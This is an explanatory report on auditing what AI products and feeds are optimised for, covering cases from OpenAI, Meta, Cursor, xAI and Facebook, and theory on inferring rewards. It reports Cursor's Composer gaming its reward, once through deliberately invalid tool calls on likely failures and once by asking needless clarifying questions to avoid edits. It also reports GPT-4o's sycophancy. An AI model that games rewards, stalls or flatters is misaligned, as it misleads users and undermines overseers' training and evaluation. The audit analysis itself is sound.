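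| Version | Helpfulness weight | Safety weight | Love weight | Change in Love reactions | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Nothing in the three columns of weights suggests that the model will start saying goodbye, because the cause was in the reward model's training data. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not finished. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Per 100,000 responses, the aggressive version received about 28 more hearts and said "bye" in about 2,100 more responses. Its average helpfulness score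 fell by 16%, although the weight on helpfulness had not changed.

"Weight" has a different meaning here than in the worked example, where weights are used to add up scores for one response. Meta gave each of its three reward models its own set of prompts and trained on them as separate tasks, so its weights balance the tasks. An auditor comparing two companies' lists would have to find out which meaning each company used.

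An auditor with access to the reward model can test for such preferences directly. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that generates possible explanations for a reward model's choices and tests them on altered responses. Using 50 pairs of responses scored by one open reward model, the method identified six likely faults, including a preference for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

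### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o became more sycophantic after OpenAI added a reward signal to a mixture that already worked. The new signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, was part of an April 2025 update. That update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

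A signal can lose influence even if its weight stays the same. If the primary signal is the only one, it supplies all the variance in reward. If engineers then add an uncorrelated signal with the same product of weight and spread, the primary signal's share drops to half, but its line in the configuration does not change. Outsiders cannot work out how far the balance moved at OpenAI without its weights and spreads. A comparison of the old and new configurations would have shown the extra signal, but not that it favoured flattery.

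The tests before launch didn't show it either. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally had good results, including on behaviour. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI A/B tested several candidates. Four employees said that users preferred the winner, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day.

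Those A/B tests were a limited check because they counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating OpenAI had just trained the model on. A model that has learned to get approval will do well on a test that measures approval. Only the expert testers had raised independent doubts, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the quantitative results.

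OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap on Sunday 27 April and began the rollback the next day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams then examined what had gone into HH and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This fits OpenAI's statement about a weakened primary signal, because only the relative influence of signals matters, and giving one more weight weakens the others.

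The thumbs signal probably does not fully explain the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, before the update that introduced the signal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon wrote that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI also calls its own explanation an early assessment and says that each of the changes may have played a part.

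### Tracing the goblins to a reward

OpenAI's later investigation went further because it had a distinctive word to search for. Its April 2026 account begins after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar and OpenAI checked the live product's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming at the time.

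Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were seeing them. At the time, users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the logs recorded their choice. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. If the mentions had come from a general internet trend, they would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

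OpenAI could not tell from the logs whether the cause was training or the instructions that came with the personality, which told the model to be playful. To find out, it used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs saved from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher. OpenAI doesn't report the size of this preference or explain how the signal acquired it.

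Goblins also appeared in answers to people who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only when the instructions were present. A configuration entry limiting the reward to the Nerdy personality would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that the reward's effects would spread to answers given without that personality.

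Reused data could carry the habit further. Developers often use a model's own outputs as examples for later supervised training, which can teach a model to imitate a tic that earned reward in an earlier run. When OpenAI searched the supervised training data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

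OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5, which was already in training by then, never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were plainly relevant; The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction. An auditor who studied only the reward signals for GPT-5.5 could have missed a source of the problem, because the habit was already in the supervised data. An auditor also needs the records of earlier models whose outputs went into that data.

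*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes a post by Arena, which had plotted the use of creature words across successive GPT models. Outsiders could see the symptom in the plot, but they could not have found the reward signal from it alone. The piece also collects people's guesses about the cause, one of which was that a few human raters had been very fond of goblins. That may be part of the answer, since OpenAI has not said why the Nerdy reward favoured goblins.

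Each step of OpenAI's search depended on someone having noticed the word "goblin". OpenAI says that no failed evaluation or jump in a training metric pointed to the problem. Codex could compare outputs with and without the word only because a person had supplied it. A habit not tied to particular words, such as agreeing with users slightly too readily, would have been much harder to search for in the same records.

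### Products that keep training on their users

Both of OpenAI's cases involved separate releases, so an investigator could at least compare one version with the next. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI features, updates some of its models several times a day based on users' reactions to them.

In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how this works for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

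0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor then releases the new version to users and collects their reactions, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours at the time. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so users benefited mainly from fewer interruptions.

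Even a fixed formula of this kind doesn't determine the objective, because *p* depends on the users. Suppose that beginners accept a certain kind of suggestion 40% of the time and experts 10%, and that the model cannot tell them apart. If 60% of users are beginners, *p* averages 28% and the reward favours making the suggestion. If the beginners' share falls to 40%, *p* averages 22% and training pushes the model towards silence, even though nobody has changed a setting.

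The formula also depends on what counts as a rejection. Cursor says its real reward is more complicated than the example and accounts for the size of a suggestion and possible jumps to other parts of the code, but it has not published the details. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to an open imitation of Cursor's method, says the software records a rejection if the user makes some other edit or does not press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who spends 12 seconds checking a good suggestion before accepting it therefore trains the model not to make it. An auditor would find this rule in the logging code rather than in the list of rewards.

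Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. It also described two faults in the reward. In one, Cursor's data pipeline at first discarded any example in which Composer had made an invalid call to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. The fault came from a data filter, which few people would think to include in a list of objectives.

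The second fault was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and code it did not write could not lower that reward, so Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Asking is often appropriate, so no single question would have looked like a fault. Cursor noticed because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code, and it changed the reward function before that rate collapsed.

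Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, and that each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. That is true of faults that annoy people, as a broken tool call usually does, but it is much less reassuring about faults that people enjoy, such as the flattery that GPT-4o users gave a thumbs-up.

For a product that trains this way, one copy of the configuration describes very little. To explain what a particular checkpoint learned, an auditor would also need the user interactions, filters and reward code used in each update since the last full training run. Cursor runs its evaluation suites on each new Composer checkpoint before release, and those results could show when a behaviour changed, but only if the suites measure that behaviour.

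## Objectives that enter after training: launch tests, system prompts and routers

Both faults that Cursor found in Composer's reward came from its training code or data. A product can also be optimised for something that isn't in any training file, because companies keep making choices after training ends. They decide which version to launch, what standing instructions to give it and which model should answer each question.

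### How picking winners adds an objective

Suppose engineers build 10 versions of a chatbot that differ only through small changes in data and settings. They train none of them to bring users back, but launch the one with the highest share of users returning the next day. If return rates across versions are normally distributed, the best of the 10 will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

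The winner will also tend to have more of any trait that goes with a high return rate. Suppose flattery has a correlation of ρ with the return rate. Measured in standard deviations, the average effect of picking the winner is

rise in flattery = ρ × rise in return rate

If ρ is 0.3, flattery rises by 0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46. Testing more versions at once strengthens the effect, though slowly:

| Versions tested | Rise in return rate | Rise in flattery at ρ = 0.3 |
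|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |

Repeating the selection matters more. If the engineers build 10 new versions around each winner, and the spread and correlation stay the same, four rounds raise flattery by 1.85 standard deviations. A version at that level flatters more than about 97% of first-round versions, even though nobody has measured or rewarded flattery.

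Real gains will be smaller because A/B tests are noisy. If the noise is as large as the true differences between versions, each round raises the return rate by 1.09 standard deviations and flattery by 0.33, so the drift is slower but in the same direction.

An auditor would look for this in an experiment register, which lists every test with the versions tried, the metrics compared and the decision made. The register has to include the losing versions, because nobody can tell what the company selected for from the versions it kept alone.

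### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

Few companies have let outsiders see such records. The fullest set is Facebook's, in documents that lawyers for the whistleblower Frances Haugen gave to Congress in 2021. They describe "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, a points system that Facebook brought into its News Feed in early 2018. According to Metz's CNN report on the documents, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a "significant" comment 30. Facebook could multiply the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.3 for strangers. A comment needed only about five different words to count as significant, so a short insult could earn as many points as a message of condolence.

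Facebook set the points in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. It also used experiments, in which some posts got a few extra likes and others a few extra comments, to predict how many more posts people would write after each kind of feedback. So despite the name "meaningful", the points partly measured what kept people posting.

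Facebook's staff then judged the new metric, MSI, by older ones. A research note from November 2019 called MSI "beneficial for most metrics" and listed daily users, revenue and time spent in the feed among those that had risen. In April 2018 the company found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. According to the note, relying less on MSI and recommending more video could make up the loss. By the end of September 2018 Facebook was using a mix of MSI and video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", which suggests that meaningful interaction was not the final aim. Someone with the complete table of points would have known the scoring formula but not the older metrics Facebook used to judge it.

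MSI also had side effects for publishers and political parties. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, blamed the change for the success of a divisive post about white people that drew 16,000 comments, while news videos and articles on self-care struggled. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%.

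An auditor would want the reasons for a setting as well as its value, as Facebook's treatment of the "angry" emoji shows. The emoji started with the same 5 points as other reactions, later fell to 1.5 and was due to drop to zero around October 2020. A configuration file would have shown only the zero, but the July 2020 proposal recorded a discussion with the communications team about whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

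A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. She said that MSI was based on considerable research, and that Facebook had tested three strengths of it on some users before launch and continued to refine the formula.

### What the Meta trial added

In February 2026 Meta had to defend its metrics before a jury in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, claimed that early use of social media had addicted her and worsened her depression. Good Morning America reported that her lawyer, Mark Lanier, put into evidence a 2016 email from Mark Zuckerberg about raising time spent on Meta's apps by 12% over three years. Daily Journal reported that jurors also saw later "milestones" for daily Instagram use, which was projected to rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026.

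Zuckerberg had told Congress that Instagram's staff had no goals for increasing time spent. *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reported that in court he acknowledged Meta once had such goals but said it had deliberately replaced them with a focus on usefulness. He also disputed Lanier's account of the milestones.

Whatever Meta called it, the 46-minute figure for Instagram was an objective if teams had to show that their launches would help reach it, and only a projection if nobody acted on it. Goal documents alone can't settle which it was, but an experiment register could, because it would show how often Meta launched a change that reduced time spent. Meta's general pursuit of engagement was hardly in dispute. In *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles* (Bansal, 2026), Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa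 Clara University, said there was ample evidence of it and that the open legal questions concerned addiction and harm.

A launch metric can also keep a safety setting from becoming the default. George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's safety features in 2022 and 2023, testified that leaders did not approve turning on Quiet Mode by default for younger teenagers. According to SBS, he said that turning the safety features on by default would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2025) cites a 2020 estimate by Meta's growth team that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year if it made accounts private by default.

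Launch decisions do not depend only on metrics. The Shorenstein Center describes Project Daisy, Instagram's trial of hiding like counts, which helped teenagers' well-being but reduced engagement. Instagram still launched the feature, partly because policymakers, journalists and academics liked the idea, but left it off by default.

Plaintiffs also allege, in a filing described by RNZ (2025), that Meta blocked tests of safety features it feared might harm growth. If so, even a complete experiment register would understate how much growth mattered, because it would omit tests that managers never allowed. Meta rejects the plaintiffs' overall account. Its spokesman Andy Stone told reporters that the full record would show over a decade of research and "real changes to protect teens", according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

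### Return rates at OpenAI

OpenAI came to watch similar numbers for ChatGPT, although it had no feed to rank. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial at the time, because the company had previously cared about whether its demonstrations impressed people. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned had become an important measure.

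That month's GPT-4o update went through more than one round of selection. Engineers made many candidates with slightly different training recipes, used evaluations of intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful, and then ran an A/B test, in which HH did best. Selection had probably begun earlier, since OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately before combining them into a candidate.

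There are two accounts of what the reviewers knew about HH's flattery. OpenAI wrote that some of its testers were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the team's worry never reached the formal review. An auditor could check this in the launch review, where managers record the evidence for a release and their reasons for approving it. OpenAI has since promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly at every launch, and to block a launch on qualitative evidence even when the A/B results look good. If it keeps these promises, there should be a record of each decision.

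Pressure to raise return rates continued after HH. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the newer, safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement".

A target for daily users counts people, not minutes, so it is compatible with OpenAI's statement that it does not try to hold people's attention. But it still gives staff a reason to prefer whichever version brings more people back, and flattery appears to help. Platformer reported that engagement fell after OpenAI made ChatGPT less sycophantic. This suggests that ρ in the calculation above is positive for ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how large ρ is.

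More of OpenAI's documents may come out in court. By June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was investigating the company (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Eight attorneys general sued in October. Many of their claims resemble those against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### A changed prompt

Someone with access to a chatbot's system prompt can change what it favours within minutes, whereas selection takes weeks of testing. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited the prompt of the Grok bot that answers users on X. The bot then kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, that the edit was unauthorised, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and broke company policy.

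Grok's training files would not have shown the unauthorised edit, because the model's parameters had not changed. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the edit got around xAI's review process. In February, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so that anyone can read them and comment on each change. It also promised a team to watch for incidents around the clock. Publication is a real gain for outsiders, who can now compare one version with the next, but it might not have exposed the May edit. A person who can bypass review may also be able to change the live prompt without touching the public copy. The record that would catch this is a prompt history taken from the running system, with the full text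 of every version, the time it went live, and who wrote and approved it.

A prompt history also helps rule out causes. Soon after the May incident, Grok produced an answer questioning the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll. The Decoder (2025) initially noted that xAI had not clarified whether the prompt change was responsible. With exact times for each prompt version, an auditor could at least check which one was in use when Grok produced that answer.

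### Routers with objectives of their own

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it consisted of several models behind a router, a component that selects which model answers each message. Many users thought it was a single model, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones. The router selects a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". After a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions of the models answer instead.

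OpenAI also keeps training the router on when users switch models, which responses they prefer and how often answers are correct. These signals can conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for some kind of question the fast model is right 80% of the time and the slow model 90%, but users prefer the fast answer 55% of the time because they dislike waiting. If the router's objective gives preference a weight of *w* and correctness the rest, the two models score

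fast = 0.55*w* + 0.80(1 − *w*)
slow = 0.45*w* + 0.90(1 − *w*)

The router sends these questions to the fast model whenever *w* is above 0.5. Raising *w* from 0.4 to 0.6 would therefore move all of them to this less accurate model and increase the error rate from 10% to 20%, without changing either model. An auditor who tested each model separately would find no change.

OpenAI has not said how it combines the signals, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the router's architecture among the details OpenAI did not disclose. Model switching is a partial signal because people switch when they notice a bad answer. A confident mistake that nobody catches may therefore count as a good routing decision.

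Cost is an obvious candidate for an unlisted objective, since reasoning models use more computing power. Analysts at SemiAnalysis argued that the router also lays the groundwork for making money from free users. They inferred this from the product's design and OpenAI's commercial position, so it is a hypothesis to test, not evidence of what the router optimises. The usage limits do show that something other than answer quality can determine which model a user gets.

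OpenAI said in the system card that it planned to merge the models soon, but parts of the product still hand questions from one model to another. ChatGPT Voice, for example, has been able to call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder questions since September, according to release notes from OpenAI (2026). To see what a router favours, an auditor needs a log that records, for each message, the model chosen, the router's version, its scores for the alternatives and any limit that overrode them.

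### Advertising and the independence of answers

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the Free and Go tiers. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads "do not influence the answers" and that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. The company labels ads, keeps them visually separate from the answer and chooses them using the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

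The technical design gives the promise some support. In October OpenAI described an ad system in which a separate language model reads the conversation and nominates ads, which then compete in an auction (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). The chatbot does not wait for the ad system and can reply even when that system is down. The ad chosen for a conversation is therefore unlikely to shape the answer beside it, but money could still influence answers in other ways.

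A system prompt can add an objective without retraining. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues tested 23 leading models and found that most would recommend a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when the operator's instructions gently nudged them to. The paper itself found that users can defeat such nudges in twelve models with a roughly thirty-token request for a table, though few users would know to make one. A prompt history would show an instruction of this kind.

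An assistant can also steer people through its questions, for instance by asking about the one feature in which a sponsor's product excels. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this with synthetic shoppers. It also cites experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, in which a persuasive chatbot led many more participants to pick sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. Those participants were not significantly less willing to keep the book when later offered a dollar instead. An audit that only counts brand names in final answers would miss influence through questions.

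OpenAI lets Free users opt out of ads in exchange for fewer daily messages, which makes an outside test easier. An auditor could create matching accounts, opt out a random half of them and ask the same shopping questions from every account. The random choice matters because people who opt out on their own may differ from those who don't. The accounts should also stay below their message limits, in case ChatGPT switches to a smaller model at the limit, as it did with GPT-5.

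The auditor would then compare how often advertised brands appear in the answers. Frequent appearances alone would prove little. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that better-known brands generally get more mentions in AI search engines, and these brands may well advertise more too. Models that judge the relevance of ads can also have this bias. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) used pairs of ads that differed only in the advertiser's name, and its comparison of two job platforms was consistent with a preference for the better-known one. A cooperative advertiser could help by switching its campaign on and off on randomly chosen days, so that the auditor could compare the same brand's mentions with and without the campaign.

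The test has to use the consumer product and many repetitions. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, evaluated 1,536 chatbot and search answers and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a question. ChatGPT's website and its programming interface had only 12% of their source domains in common on average, so results from one may not hold for the other. If a brand's share of answers is *p* without ads and *q* with them, the usual formula for the number of answers needed in each group is

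n = 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*q* − *p*)²

Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% takes about 350 answers per group, but detecting a rise from 30% to 33% takes about 3,800. These sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, provided that the answers are independent. A modest audit could therefore miss a small bias even if it is worth a lot to an advertiser.

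Even a very large test of this kind would miss any influence that ad revenue had on which model OpenAI launches. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced bids per click (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026), so it can earn more when more people click. Suppose it tests several versions of a model and keeps the one that earns the most. That version might turn conversations towards shopping slightly more often, even though its answers never depend on a particular ad. Accounts with and without ads would get the same model, so comparing them would show no difference. OpenAI's promise does not mention launch decisions, so an auditor would have to check the experiment register and launch reviews to see whether the metrics included ad clicks or revenue.

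## What can be inferred from outputs and logs

An auditor who cannot get a company's experiment register or launch reviews can still try to infer a product's objective from its decisions. This works only to the extent that the objective is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of the kind available would single out one objective among the candidates. Often several very different objectives would produce the same decisions.

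### Recovering ranking weights from the order of posts

The earlier comparison of X's weights used two posts, A and B. If only likes and replies count, with weights L and R, an auditor who sees post A ranked above post B can infer only that R is less than 16L. This rules out X's 2023 reply-to-like weight ratio and fits the August 2026 ratio of 10, but it also fits a ratio of 2 or a formula that ignores replies.

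A second pair of posts gives a second limit. Say post C has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a reply, and post D has 0.18 and 0.02. If C comes first, R must be more than 8L, so the two limits together put R/L between 8 and 16. The threshold for each such pair is the difference in like chances divided by the difference in reply chances, and the order of the posts shows whether R/L is above or below it.

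How quickly the range narrows depends on the pairs compared. Suppose the auditor starts out knowing only that the ratio is between 0 and 32. If the auditor can always find a pair with its threshold in the middle of the remaining range, each comparison halves the range, so five comparisons leave a range 1 wide and nine leave one narrower than 0.1. If the thresholds instead fall at random, and the true ratio is equally likely to be anywhere in the original range, the average width left after *m* comparisons is 64/(*m* + 2). Reducing the average width to 1 then takes 62 comparisons, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 638.

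Engineers who reconstruct signals from yes-or-no measurements face the same problem. *Quantization and Compressive Sensing* (2014) explains that as the set of possible answers shrinks, a new measurement becomes less likely to divide it, so the error after *m* measurements falls in proportion to 1/*m*. According to *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation* (2014), the error can't fall faster than that, however the analyst processes the measurements. The auditor can get round this limit by choosing each new pair based on the earlier ones.

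No number of comparisons can reveal the absolute size of the weights, because only the ratios between them affect the order. A known fixed quantity in the formula would solve this. For example, if the auditor knew that the feed hides any post scoring below 0.1, they could learn something about scale from which posts appeared.

Logged scores are far more informative than an order. Suppose a trace records a score of 0.15 for A and 0.12 for B, along with the predicted chances of a like and a reply (0.20 and 0.01 for A, 0.04 and 0.02 for B). The auditor then has two equations:

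0.20L + 0.01R = 0.15
0.04L + 0.02R = 0.12

The only solution is L = 0.5 and R = 5, which are X's weights from August 2026. An auditor can therefore calculate the weights exactly from two complete records, but could only approximate them from hundreds of comparisons.

### When the predictions are missing or move together

These calculations need the predicted probabilities, which outsiders don't normally see. A post's public like count is a poor substitute because the predictions depend on the viewer. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the ranking of Instagram's main feed, the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's past rate of liking. Much of the prediction therefore reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post.

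Even with the predictions, an auditor may be unable to recover the weights if the predictions rise and fall together. Suppose a reader's predicted chance of replying is always one tenth of the predicted chance of liking. A formula with weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply then gives every post the same score as a formula with weights of 1 and 0. The first formula gives half its points for replies and the second ignores them, but no amount of such data could distinguish the two. In real feeds the predictions are not perfectly proportional, but the more closely they move together, the more the estimated weights depend on a few unusual posts.

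Another limit on inferring weights from rankings comes from *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming* (2011). Suppose the two posts in every pair differ by exactly 10 percentage points in their chance of a like and by exactly 10 in their chance of a reply, in either direction. Weights of 1 on likes and 0 on replies then always produce the same order as weights of 1 and ½, because the difference in likes decides every comparison. An auditor could not learn from any number of such pairs whether replies count.

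Instagram provides a real example of two formulas with different meanings and the same effect. Its engineers wanted to credit a post for beating the viewer's usual behaviour as well as for its raw prediction. If *p* is the predicted chance of a like, *b* the viewer's usual rate, and *w* and *v* two weights, the simplest version is

*w* × *p* + *v* × (*p* − *b*) = (*w* + *v*) × *p* − *v* × *b*

The last term is the same for every post the viewer might see at that moment, so it cannot affect the order. As Chen and colleagues point out, this version ranks posts exactly as a larger weight on the raw prediction would. An outsider who saw only the feed could not tell whether Instagram was rewarding likes or likes above the viewer's usual rate. The terms Instagram actually uses are nonlinear. One form is max(0, *p* − *b*), which gives no credit when *p* is below the usual rate, so it can change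 the order.

Instagram would also be hard to audit from its feed because it multiplies some groups of terms together, uses one formula for the top of a session and another for the bulk of the feed, and can introduce a new term within hours. An auditor who pooled several weeks of feeds might estimate an average formula that was never used for any user. Meta also tunes the weights automatically against a few top-level metrics. As with Facebook's points system, an auditor could not identify those metrics even from perfectly recovered weights.

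### Rewards that no behaviour can tell apart

The general version of this problem is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain a given behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises all the rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero for everything, under which all behaviour is equally good.

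Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much different kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function. They consider a system that moves between a finite number of states. In each state it takes an action, which leads to a next state with some probability, and the reward can depend on the state, the action and the next state. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

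One change that behaviour can't reveal is potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ to each state and turns the reward R into

R′ = R + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 while a reader is absorbed in an app and 0 otherwise. R′ then adds 9 points when the reader becomes absorbed, subtracts 1 for each further step they stay absorbed, and subtracts 10 when they stop. If they stop after one step, the discounted extra reward is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If they never stop, it is 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 9 − 9 = 0. An auditor who inferred R′ might report that the app earns points for absorbing people, but R′ leads to the same behaviour as a reward that ignores absorption.

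A second invisible change moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a notification is equally likely to lead to a purchase or an hour of scrolling. A reward of 10 for the purchase and 0 for the scrolling averages 5, and so does the reverse. The system will send the notification equally often under either reward, so an auditor can't tell from its behaviour which outcome is rewarded.

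The table gives four of the theorems in plain terms. Each assumes unlimited data.

| What the auditor observes | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisy choices in every state, where an action's probability is proportional to e^(β × its advantage) and β is known | Potential shaping, and shifts between outcomes that keep the average |
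| Noisy comparisons between any two possible stretches of behaviour, following a similar known formula | Only the rewards for impossible events |
| Error-free comparisons between the same stretches | At least the overall scale; in some settings, everything except the order of single-step rewards and which of them are zero |

Noisy choices reveal more about what a system optimises than perfect ones do. How often a system picks the second-best action shows how much worse that action is by the system's objective, whereas error-free choices show only that the action is worse. This advantage depends on knowing the precise form of the noise.

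Many of these ambiguities are harmless for someone who just wants to compute good behaviour in the same environment, as Skalse and colleagues stress. They matter more to an auditor, who usually wants to know what a system will do when conditions change. For example, if a redesign made the notification lead to a purchase 80% of the time, the first reward would average 8 and the reverse would average 2. Skalse and colleagues also prove that for any true reward, there is a second reward that fits the original data equally well but takes any chosen values, on average, for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed. The proof relies on rewards that can depend on the next state.

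Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. Two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each resolves something the other does not. In the CoinRun experiment, for example, agents that sought the coin and agents that ran to the right behaved alike until the researchers moved the coin.

These theorems also assume that the auditor has the right model of how behaviour follows from reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis to cases where that model is wrong, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends it to agents that discount the future non-exponentially.

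### Goals and mistakes

Inferring a reward from behaviour is much harder without a model of how behaviour follows from reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward R and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and errors. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

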